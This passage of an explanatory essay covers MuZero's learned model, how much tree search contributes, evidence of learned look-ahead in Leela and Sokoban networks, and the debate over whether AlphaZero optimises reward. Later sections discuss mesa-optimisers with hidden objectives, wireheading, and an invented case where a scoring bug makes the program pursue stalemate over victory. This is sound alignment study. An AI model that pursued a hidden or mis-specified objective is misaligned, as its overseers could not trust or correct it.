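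Atari games award points throughout, so the search has to count rewards along the way. If a simulation passes through predicted rewards r₁ and r₂ and reaches a leaf with value v, it carries back the total

r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × v

where γ, the discount, makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of 1 and 0 and a leaf value of 5, the total is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05. MuZero uses a discount of 0.997 in Atari, and of 1 in board games, where only the result matters.

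MuZero still gets some help from the rules, in the form of a list of the legal moves in the actual position. It gets no such list for later positions in its search, so the search can include illegal moves there, but the policy soon gives them almost no probability because they never occur in the games it learns from. The search can also continue past checkmate. This should do little harm, because the network is trained to keep predicting the same result after a game has ended.

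### Training on five imagined steps

Suppose MuZero has stored a game of chess that it played against itself. The training program picks a position from the game and gives it to h. It then gives g the next five moves of the stored game, one after another, without any of the positions that resulted. The prediction network outputs a policy and a value for the starting state and for each of the five imagined states, and the training program compares them with the record of the game. The loss is

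l = Σ [reward error(uₖ, rₖ) + value error(zₖ, vₖ) + policy error(πₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the steps k from 0 to 5. Here uₖ is the reward that the program actually received, πₖ is the list of proportions in which its search visited the moves at that point, and zₖ is the target for the value. As in AlphaZero, the last term discourages large weights.

In board games, z is the final result, and the reward term is omitted because there are no points to win before the end. An Atari game can last half an hour, so z is instead the discounted total of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the value at the end of them. MuZero therefore learns its Atari values partly from its own earlier estimates.

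This loss doesn't specify what a hidden state should contain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the step from one hidden state to the next has no target of its own, so gradient descent corrects it only through later predictions. If the dynamics network drops a bishop from the hidden state and the value predicted three moves later is wrong as a result, that error changes the weights of all three networks. Training doesn't correct the omission if it never affects a prediction.

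### Value equivalence

A model can be wrong in many details and still correctly predict how much reward a plan will bring. Schrittwieser and colleagues call a model value equivalent if a sequence of actions from the same starting point brings the same total reward in the model as in the real environment.

Christopher Grimm and colleagues turned this into a general definition in 2020. It uses the Bellman update, a standard calculation that looks one step ahead. When each action leads to one definite next state s′, the update is

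(Tv)(s) = Σ π(a | s) × [r(s, a) + γ × v(s′)]

where the sum runs over the actions a. This is the expected reward from following policy π for one step, plus the discounted value that the function v gives to wherever the step leads. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) summarise the definition in *What model does MuZero learn?*: a model is value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if it gives the correct update over a chosen number of steps for every member of both sets. In a variant called proper value equivalence, the number of steps goes to infinity and the value functions drop out. The model must then give each policy in the set its true long-run value.

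For example, suppose two doors lead to different rooms, each containing only a prize worth 5. A model in which both doors open into the same room is false, but it gives every policy its true value. Now suppose the room on the right is empty and a program always goes left. A model with a prize behind both doors still gives the program's policy its true value, but it badly overrates any policy that goes right.

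A program is guaranteed to find the best plan only if its model is right about both doors. More generally, according to He and colleagues, proper value equivalence has to hold for every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always picks the same action in the same state. MuZero's training data come only from policies it has followed. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2021 that a simplified version of MuZero's loss sets an upper limit on how far a model falls short of proper value equivalence, but how close MuZero gets in practice is an empirical question.

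### Results in board games and on Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero separately on each game. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although it did less computation for each position in the search tree. They suggest that hidden states keep the results of computation from earlier in the search, so each further step adds to the network's analysis of the position.

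For Atari they compared scores with those of human testers, using

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, random play scores 1.7, the human testers scored 30.5 and MuZero scored 864. That is about 3,000% on a scale where random play is 0% and the human testers are 100%. MuZero's median across 57 games was 2,041%. The best earlier program, R2D2, which had no model, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. A variant of MuZero that re-ran its search on its past games with newer networks needed far less experience, reaching a median of 731% after 200 million frames. The best earlier program trained on that many frames reached 431%.

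The medians don't show that MuZero scored below the human testers in six games and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must get through a long series of obstacles before earning any points. A likely reason for the zero score is that a program that has never earned a point can meet its training objective perfectly by always predicting zero. Training then does nothing to make its model represent keys, ladders or anything else.

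Extra search improved MuZero's play much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero had trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to ten seconds, it continued to improve and kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched using the true rules. In Atari, where it had trained with 50 simulations, the average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. Even with a single simulation, which amounts to playing straight from the policy, it scored well. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models were less accurate, and that by the end of training the policy had learned most of what search could add.

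### What the hidden state contains

Training does not require MuZero's hidden states to describe the game, but researchers have tested whether they do. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. They trained MuZero on a small Go board, on Gomoku (five in a row) and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In familiar positions, the decoded boards showed the stones accurately. The decoded Atari screens were roughly right, but the ball was sometimes missing in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred.

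They then decoded states that the dynamics network had predicted. In the board games, these states stayed close to actual play even over long sequences, though some stones were misplaced. In Atari, they stayed close to the real game for about five steps, which is as far ahead as the networks had been trained to predict. In one Gomoku search, the decoded board became blurred wherever the search had placed a stone on an occupied point. The value estimates stayed accurate for about ten simulated moves after a game was over, so the network had learned to retain the result.

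This is weaker evidence about ordinary MuZero because the decoder's errors also helped to train MuZero's own networks, which pushed the hidden state to preserve the picture. Conversely, the hidden state may include a ball that is missing from the decoded screen, since the decoder may fail to draw something so small. However, the decoder did not greatly change how well the program played, so a hidden state that describes the board is at least compatible with MuZero's normal strength.

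There is also a theoretical reason to expect such descriptions. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a problem simple enough for proofs, in which a controller steers a system using noisy measurements and incurs a cost that depends on the squares of the system's state and the controller's actions. They proved that a learner trained to predict only accumulated costs will, with enough data, find a nearly optimal controller. The learner's hidden state also comes to match the best possible estimate of the system's true state, apart from a change of coordinates. The proof assumes that every part of the true state eventually affects the cost.

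The change of coordinates can cause problems for a learner like MuZero. Rotating the hidden state doesn't change the predicted costs, so a model that learns only from single steps may use one set of axes before a step and a different set after it. Tian and colleagues recommend training over several steps, which MuZero does, or aligning the axes separately.

In Go, nearly every stone can affect the result, so keeping track of the whole board helps a network predict results well. In a video game, the network can discard the scenery. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) counts MuZero's model as a world model, and it is reasonable to call the hidden state a belief about the parts of the world that are relevant to the reward. But MuZero's objective determines what its model learns, whereas the optimiser picture usually treats the model and the objective as separate parts, so that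 the same knowledge could serve any goal.

We would therefore expect the model to be less useful for new goals, and Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) found some evidence of this in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They tested MuZero on Procgen, a set of video games that can generate new levels. After training on 500 levels of each game, MuZero did better on unseen levels than a closely matched program without a model. Also training the hidden state to predict future observations improved its performance further. The same methods helped less when a simulated robot arm had to perform new tasks with new reward functions.

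### Where the learned model goes wrong

He and colleagues measured directly how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 copies on Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, where the player lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the discounted reward it really brought with the reward that MuZero's model predicted:

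error = |Σ γᵏrₖ − Σ γᵏr̂ₖ|

Here rₖ is the real reward at step k and r̂ₖ the predicted one.

The first test used the policy that had gathered the training data, for which the model should be most accurate. Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew with every further step, even within the five or ten steps the model had been trained to predict. So MuZero's model is not fully value equivalent even for MuZero's own behaviour.

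Next they ranked every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) by how likely MuZero was to choose it. In all three games, the model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. They also saved copies of each program during training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that the same program learned later. A deeper search in such a model would not help, because the model does not give the better policy a high value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the models were tested only five steps ahead.

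To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search with and without the network's policy prior. Without it, the search started with no preference among actions. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the outcome would depend on the model itself. In Cart Pole, the search without the prior worked to some extent, though much worse than the same search with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

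With the prior restored, searching in the learned model beat playing from the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The gains were small compared with those from searching with the true rules. This test was harsher than MuZero's normal conditions because it left out the value network. In its normal form, MuZero played substantially better with search than without in all three games, although He and colleagues caution that part of this advantage may come from the value network.

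The policy prior saves effort in AlphaZero by directing the search to promising moves, and in MuZero it also keeps the search among actions the program often takes, where the model is most accurate. When He and colleagues removed the prior in Cart Pole, the search visited less familiar actions and the model's errors grew.

Grill and colleagues showed that a very large search departs further from the prior, which in MuZero means relying on the model's predictions about unusual actions. Guei and colleagues found that performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations, while in Go and Gomoku it continued to rise. Their measurements suggest that performance held up in Go because the errors in imagined values went in both directions, so averaging over many states cancelled much of the error, which it could not have done if the errors had all gone the same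 way.

### What the search contributes

If the search in MuZero stays near the policy, it may contribute little. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested how much it contributes by removing it from different parts of the system. They used eight tasks: Ms. Pacman, a simplified version of it with changeable mazes, the Atari game Hero, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board and three simulated control problems. A score of 0% matches a random policy, and 100% matches full MuZero.

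| What the full tree search does | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the program looks one step ahead to set its training targets | 46.7% |
| Chooses actions during training | 66.7% |
| Sets the policy's training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and chooses actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search thus comes during training, when it gives the policy better moves to imitate and leads the program into situations from which it learns more. After training, the policy can play almost as well without search. In a separate comparison that left out Go, searching at test time improved performance by 7.4 percentage points. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a control problem in which the program must swing up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from test-time search.

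The search during training can also be quite simple. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps and still got reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that MuZero could learn Ms. Pacman with six simulations per move, too few to try each of the eight actions once. Ivo Danihelka and colleagues later improved the planning method and, as He and colleagues report, got strong play in Go with only two or four simulations per search. A search that small can compare a few candidate moves but cannot explore a deep tree of replies, so most of the skill must be in the networks.

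Search still matters during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero's networks on Ms. Pacman with a standard method that uses no search, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The trained policy plays well without search largely because it learned to imitate search during training. AlphaZero also relies on this kind of amortised search. A trained policy might also look ahead within its own network, and experiments of this kind cannot rule that out.

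### How far the search can depart from the policy

On the optimiser picture, the dangerous plans are untried ones that the system finds by searching its model. MuZero's search finds better moves than its policy would alone, most clearly in Go, but mostly by choosing among moves to which the policy already gives a fairly high probability. The search's estimates of how good a plan is also become less reliable the further the plan is from the program's usual behaviour.

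An inaccurate model is only part of the reason. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one level before going deeper, without using the policy. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator of the game in place of the learned model. In Sokoban, five steps of this search try each of the five available actions once, and the program then takes the action with the highest estimated value. This did far worse than the policy alone. The fault must lie in the value function, which evidently gave some bad and unfamiliar actions high values. Like minimax, this kind of search tends to choose such overvalued actions.

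Over a whole training run, however, MuZero's policy moves very far from its starting point, which is close to random play. The program plays real games with each slightly improved policy, and the results correct its model and value function for the kinds of positions it will search next. After many repetitions, it reaches strategies that no search using its early models could have found. This process depends on being able to test each policy repeatedly in real games and to lose without harm.

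Someone who expects advanced AI to be a goal-directed optimiser can reply that this dependence is a weakness of small models with narrow experience. MuZero's results in Go support that reply, since its learned model was good enough for searches a hundred times longer than those in training. Anand and colleagues' finding that training on more varied levels improved play on new ones also supports it.

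Hamrick and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that a better model alone would not be enough. They trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for programs trained on few mazes. Even with the simulator, performance levelled off well below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved, because the programs' policies and value functions had not learned to deal with those mazes.

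## Game-playing networks that look ahead without a search program

MuZero still plays many Atari games well when it plays straight from its policy, without the search code that compares plans. A critic of the optimiser picture can argue from this that deleting the search code removes the optimiser but leaves much of the skill, though this holds only if the remaining network has not learned to compare plans by itself. Researchers have measured how well such networks play without search, and have examined what a few of them compute.

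### Telling look-ahead from stored results

An explicit search, such as AlphaZero's, is visible in the code that compares lines of play. Amortised search is harder to recognise because only the results of past searches remain in the network's weights. A network that relied on it alone might recommend sacrificing a bishop near a castled king because past searches often favoured this in similar positions, without representing anything that happens after the sacrifice. A network with learned look-ahead represents some of what happens afterwards and uses it to choose the current move, although nobody programmed it to.

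A network can have both amortised search and learned look-ahead, because the first describes where its skill came from and the second describes what it computes as it plays. Gradient descent might even produce look-ahead because looking ahead is an efficient way to reproduce the results of a search.

Strong play doesn't show which of these a network is doing, so researchers have to look inside it. They can train a probe, a small separate model that tries to read a future move from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can change those numbers and see whether the chosen move changes. Even if it does, the network may be following only one line of play, which is less than a search. To show that it searches, researchers would need evidence that it represents several lines, scores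 them, and switches between them when the scores change. It would also help to know whether the network chooses better moves when it has more time to compute, as a tree search usually does.

### How strong the networks are on their own

In Go, the full program is far stronger than its network. In their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues gave the program an Elo rating of 5,185 and the network alone a rating of 3,055. The Elo formula predicts the weaker player's share of the points as

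expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(rating gap / 400))

which for a gap of 2,130 points is about one win in 200,000 games. Still, the network without any search was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which did search, had a rating of 3,144 and beat the European champion Fan Hui.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and its open-source relative Leela Chess Zero, each with and without its tree search.

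| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

AlphaZero's rating drops by 693 Elo points when it plays from its policy alone, which gives it an expected score of about 2% against the full version. The value network does better, but it needs ordinary code to try every legal move, evaluate each resulting position and pick the best, which is an explicit search one move deep. Only the policy column shows play without hand-written code that compares outcomes.

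Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much of Stockfish's search a network could absorb. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, for a total of 15.3 billion estimates. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million weights and a tournament rating of 2299. It solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have solved most of them from memory.

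The same network reached a rating of 2895 against people playing fast games on the site Lichess, a rating that Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299. To explain the gap, they suggest that people resign lost games that a program would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a different chess network, reports a rating of 2505 for Ruoss and colleagues' network. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because nobody has tested them at the slow time limits of serious tournaments.

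Without a search, the network sometimes fails to win completely won positions, because many moves have a predicted winning chance near 100% and it keeps no record of a plan from one move to the next. It can start towards one checkmate and then switch to another. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that relies on Stockfish, a search program. When the network and Stockfish both score the top five moves above 99%, the "searchless" player uses Stockfish's choice.

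Networks that play without a search tree have since improved. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) adapted the transformer to the geometry of the board and trained it on games that Leela had played against itself with search. The network's policy alone rated 2374 in a tournament where Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was fixed at 2299, and it used less than a fiftieth of that network's computation per move. With a programmed comparison of all legal moves, it rated 2466. The new network also added more than 100 rating points to the full Leela program, which went on to win several tournaments against fields that included Stockfish.

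Search still adds a great deal. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a program that is rated 1,658 when it plays from its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A network can play chess very well on its own, but none of these ratings shows whether it does so by looking ahead.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

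Leela's network suits this question because it keeps a separate list of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Each of its 15 layers has 24 components, called attention heads, that pass information between squares. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the tree search and studied the policy alone. They count each player's turn as one move, so the player who makes the first move also makes the third.

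The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and looked for those that rules of thumb would not solve. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also required the large network to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, since a network that fails a puzzle is unlikely to represent its solution. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4.

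For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered position, for instance by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked but the small network barely reacted. They ran the large network on both positions. Then they ran it on the original again, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the network now thinks much less of the winning move, the replaced numbers carried information that it needed. They measured the drop in log odds, which for a move with probability p are

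log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the square where the *third* move would land (h4 in the example) in the middle layers, and the square where the first move lands in the last layers. Replacing the third-move square's activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing those of the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

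Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. When they set that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. When they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. The network apparently uses these heads to work out what the piece would do after reaching that square.

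A probe trained on the network's activations predicted the third move's landing square correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

The interventions are the strongest part of this evidence because they show that the network's choice of move depends on information about a later move. Jenner and colleagues state that they have no precise account of how the network computes that information, and that they tested for look-ahead along one line of play but not whether the network compares several. The puzzles they used were also unusually hard. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects were much weaker in the other puzzles. They add that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do.

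Puzzle results may also be weak evidence of how well a network plays ordinary games. Miłosz and colleagues trained the Chessformer network further on puzzles alone. It improved at puzzles more than any other version they tried, but lost roughly 260 rating points in ordinary games.

### Longer lines and competing moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same Leela network on longer lines. His probes could also identify the fifth and seventh moves, though less accurately the further ahead they were. Accuracy for the seventh move, the player's fourth, was low but still better than on a random network. He also found that the attention head in layer 12 can connect the first move with the third and, in longer puzzles, with the fifth and seventh.

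The mechanism is partly specialised to the type of position. Future moves have a strong effect when the opponent has just captured the player's piece and the player moves elsewhere, but little effect when the player captures the piece that has just moved. The same head matters most in lines that end in checkmate, and a different one matters more in lines that don't. When the square of the opponent's reply differed from the player's squares, Cruz found no case where it had a large direct effect. This is unexpected if the network runs anything like minimax, which depends on the opponent's best reply, although his probes did find some information about these replies.

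To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and the network gave each a probability near one half. He then replaced activations on the square where one line's third move would land. This often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. This is the best evidence so far that the network weighs alternatives, but the probabilities of all moves must sum to 1, so anything that weakens one candidate strengthens the rest. The network may assess each candidate separately and compare them only when it converts those assessments into probabilities.

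Lin, Jin and colleagues found something close to this in a newer Leela network (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026). They broke its activations into thousands of simpler features and identified the hundred that most influenced each of the two most likely moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by under 2% where the network strongly preferred one move. Features that supported the same move affected one another much more than features that supported different moves did.

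Assessing a few candidates in parallel, each with a little look-ahead, would be a small search, though it can be a poor one. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White can give checkmate at once with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the mate, raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence. A search program that tried every move once could not make this mistake, because it would detect the checkmate by applying the rules.

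The network can also find a winning move and not play it. Miłosz and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sandmann and colleagues of a smaller network in the Leela family. In many puzzles, the network's middle layers arrived at the winning move, but the last layer replaced it with a safer one. Miłosz and colleagues found a related pattern in the Chessformer network, where the correct move was the second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on which move these networks choose, whereas in AlphaZero the tree search determines the final choice.

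Cruz concedes that his methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might learn to mark h4 as a deadly square for a rook without working through the moves that bring the rook there. However, some of the findings would be odd if the network only stored patterns, especially the reuse of one attention head at different distances into the future. A plausible reading is that the network recognises patterns that span several moves and links a few of them together.

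### Planning in networks trained on Sokoban

Sokoban offers a cleaner test. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play by trial and error, with no tree search, no separate model of the game and no examples from a search program. The network is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations from one step to the next. It solved more levels when it ran for a few extra steps before its first move.

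Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Mohammad Taufeeque and Adam Gleave followed this up in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their network often began a level with moves that did nothing to solve it, although every step carried a small penalty. It did this less when they gave it extra computation at the start. Apparently, the network had learned in training to make these moves because the extra time to work out a solution was worth the penalty.

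In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network of the same design. Using probes on its activations, they could predict where the player would walk and in which directions it would push the boxes. These plans became more accurate as the network ran for longer. When they edited the activations to represent a different route, the network tended to follow it. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at the same time, much as in some hand-written search programs.

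The Sokoban results are stronger evidence of planning than anything from Leela, because they combine readable plans, successful interventions and a benefit from extra computation. Leela's network can't use extra computation within a single move, since it passes through its 15 layers only once. But the Sokoban networks have only about a million weights, and they plan routes for boxes in a small grid.

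### Whether a supplied search discourages a learned one

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained network that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented within it. They worried that this objective might differ from the one used in training, and that good behaviour during training would not reveal the difference.

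People wrote AlphaZero's tree search, so it isn't a mesa-optimiser. The network that the search runs on every new position might still contain one, and there are two opposing expectations about whether it does.

A network that works inside a search program would gain little from learning to search itself. The program already looks ahead using exact rules, so the network's limited capacity is better used to judge positions quickly. Search is also complicated for a network to learn, and a partly learned search algorithm may be useless, which would make it hard for gradient descent to build one gradually.

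The second expectation is based on AlphaZero's training, which rewards the network for predicting the conclusions of hundreds of simulations. General principles may be enough for this in a quiet position, but in a sharp one the right answer can depend on exactly where one pawn stands, so a network that calculates a few moves ahead will match the search better than one that relies on general principles. Even partial look-ahead, such as detecting one forced checkmate two moves away, reduces the network's errors, so gradient descent can build up the ability in steps.

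Leela's network counts against the strong form of the first expectation, because it learned some look-ahead even though its developers built it to serve a tree search. They trained it on the output of searches by an earlier network, which is the condition under which the second expectation predicts look-ahead. But this is a single case, and nobody in these studies trained two otherwise identical networks, one on search results and the other only on game results, to see which looked further ahead. The Sokoban networks learned to look ahead through trial and error, so training on search results is not necessary.

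A weaker form of the first expectation may still be true: supplying a search program might reduce how much look-ahead a network learns without preventing it. These results also may not apply to AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million weights, about a quarter as many as the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, and a different structure. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, which resembles Leela's in design and strength, may also have learned to look ahead, but they did not test this.

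The findings also bear on the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Drexler, though neither claimed that a chess network would settle it. The network uses one mechanism for the third, fifth and seventh moves, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that gradient descent will find shared patterns that solve many problems at once. But it handles checkmates, captures and individual pieces separately, which fits better with Drexler's view that training for a bounded task produces something narrow.

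By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, Leela's network has some of what a mesa-optimiser needs. It represents future moves, uses them to choose its next move, and probably assesses more than one candidate. Researchers have not found a procedure inside it that can take an arbitrary plan, predict the result and score it against an objective. The Sokoban networks come closer to having one, but only for one kind of puzzle. Deleting AlphaZero's tree search would therefore remove the only part of the program known to compare plans in general. It would also remove the setting that lets an operator get better moves by using more computation. The remaining network might still look a few moves ahead, but Leela's network, which does this, can miss a checkmate on the next move.

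## What AlphaZero aims at: reward, victory or a learned estimate

AlphaZero's tree search compares lines of play by a score, and that score might make the program aim at any of three things. The first is the reward, the number that the training code recorded at the end of each self-play game. The second is victory in the current game, as the rules of chess define it. The third is the value network's estimate of the positions at the leaves of the tree. Aiming at any of these would usually lead to the same moves, so we need an artificial example to tell them apart.

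### A position where the three disagree

Suppose a bug in the code that scores finished games gives 0 for checkmate and +1 for stalemating the opponent, which means leaving them with no legal move when they are not in check. Under the real rules, stalemate is a draw. AlphaZero trains with this code and later reaches a position with three possible moves. After each one, every further move is forced, and the game passes through four unfinished positions before it ends.

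| Move | How the game ends | Result under the rules of chess | Reward under the faulty code | Network's estimate of each unfinished position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AlphaZero gives checkmate | +1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | AlphaZero gives stalemate | 0 | +1 | 0.7 |
| C | AlphaZero has an extra queen, but the opponent draws by repeating the position | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

A program aiming at victory would play A, one aiming at reward would play B, and one aiming at the network's estimate would play C.

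AlphaZero's choice depends on how far it searches. The first four simulations through each move return only estimates, and C has the highest average. Later simulations reach the end of the game and return the score from the code. After 40 visits to each move, the average for C falls to 4 × 0.9 / 40 = 0.09 and the average for A to 0.01. The average for B rises to (4 × 0.7 + 36 × 1) / 40 = 0.97, so the program plays B.

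Suppose someone corrects the scoring code before a match but keeps the old network. After 40 visits each, A averages 0.91 and B 0.07, so the program plays A. The result of a deep search depends on the score the code currently gives to finished games, while the result of a shallow one depends on what the network learned from past scores.

The real AlphaZero had correct scoring code, so reward and victory ranked finished games in the same order, and no move could show which one the program was aiming at. The network's estimate could still differ from both, and this possibility underlies a long argument between Gwern and the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

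### Turner's account of reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. In the example above, where the task is to win, such an agent would choose B over A.

Turner doubts that training will usually produce agents like this, because of what reward does during training. In the methods he had in mind, called policy gradients, the program takes an action, receives a reward and then adjusts its weights:

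change in weight = step size × reward × slope of log p

where p is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. Suppose a network has one weight for each of two actions and gives each action a probability of 50%. With a step size of 0.4, a reward of 1 raises the chosen action's probability to about 60%, a reward of 2 raises it to about 69%, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. Reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and the network need not represent reward anywhere.

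His example is an agent that people reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led the agent to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the agent later discovers that a button triggers the reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, because it has never acted for the sake of reward.

Turner rejects the argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. He replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training that rewards reaching the goal also rewards reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about that. He concedes that many people care about pleasure for its own sake to some degree, and expects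 intelligent agents to have some weaker motives of that kind.

Some theorems also guarantee that certain learning algorithms will end up with the policy that gets the most reward. Turner considers them irrelevant to real agents, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. That objection is much weaker for board games, because AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harm. One would therefore expect its behaviour to follow reward more closely than a robot's.

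AlphaZero also uses reward differently. Its value network learns to predict the game result, so the program contains an estimate of future reward by design. When Gwern asked Turner in what sense a tree search fails to optimise reward, Turner answered that such algorithms do optimise it. A September 2023 note at the top of Turner's essay limits its argument to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which learn a policy without planning in a model.

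### The exchange over AlphaZero

The argument resumed in March 2024, when *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) criticised a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had written that reinforcement learning typically creates "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal", and that as such a system grew more intelligent it would tend towards wireheading, or taking control of the signal itself. Turner called this nonsense and wrote that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward.

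In the comments, Gwern complained that Turner was treating programs like AlphaZero as annoying exceptions, even though people plan and search and an advanced AI presumably would too. Turner replied that AlphaZero is not an exception. Its value network learns from reward, and its search improves on the network's judgements while still relying on them. He argued that this does not make the whole system optimise reward directly, and that it might instead optimise something that accompanied reward in the past, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger". He would call reward the target if most of the system's "optimization power" came from searching over the reward itself.

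Gwern answered that the search does optimise the reward, because with enough simulations it would cover the complete game tree. Every leaf would then be a finished game with its true result, and the network's mistakes would no longer matter. The network's estimates themselves come from rewards, and training keeps correcting them. He concluded that the network is only a cache, a store of earlier answers that saves time without changing what is being calculated.

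Gwern cited Turner's earlier concession about tree search. Turner replied that the concession covered only searches that apply the reward itself at the leaves or work backwards from finished games. Both therefore accept that a search over true results optimises reward, but they disagree about whether AlphaZero is close enough to such a search.

Turner's criterion doesn't settle this, because nobody in the exchange explained how to measure optimisation power. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger with its search than without it, so one could credit the search with the difference. But the network learned much of its skill by imitating earlier searches, and Gwern could credit that to search as well. It is easier to check which scores a search of realistic size uses.

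### What 800 simulations can reach

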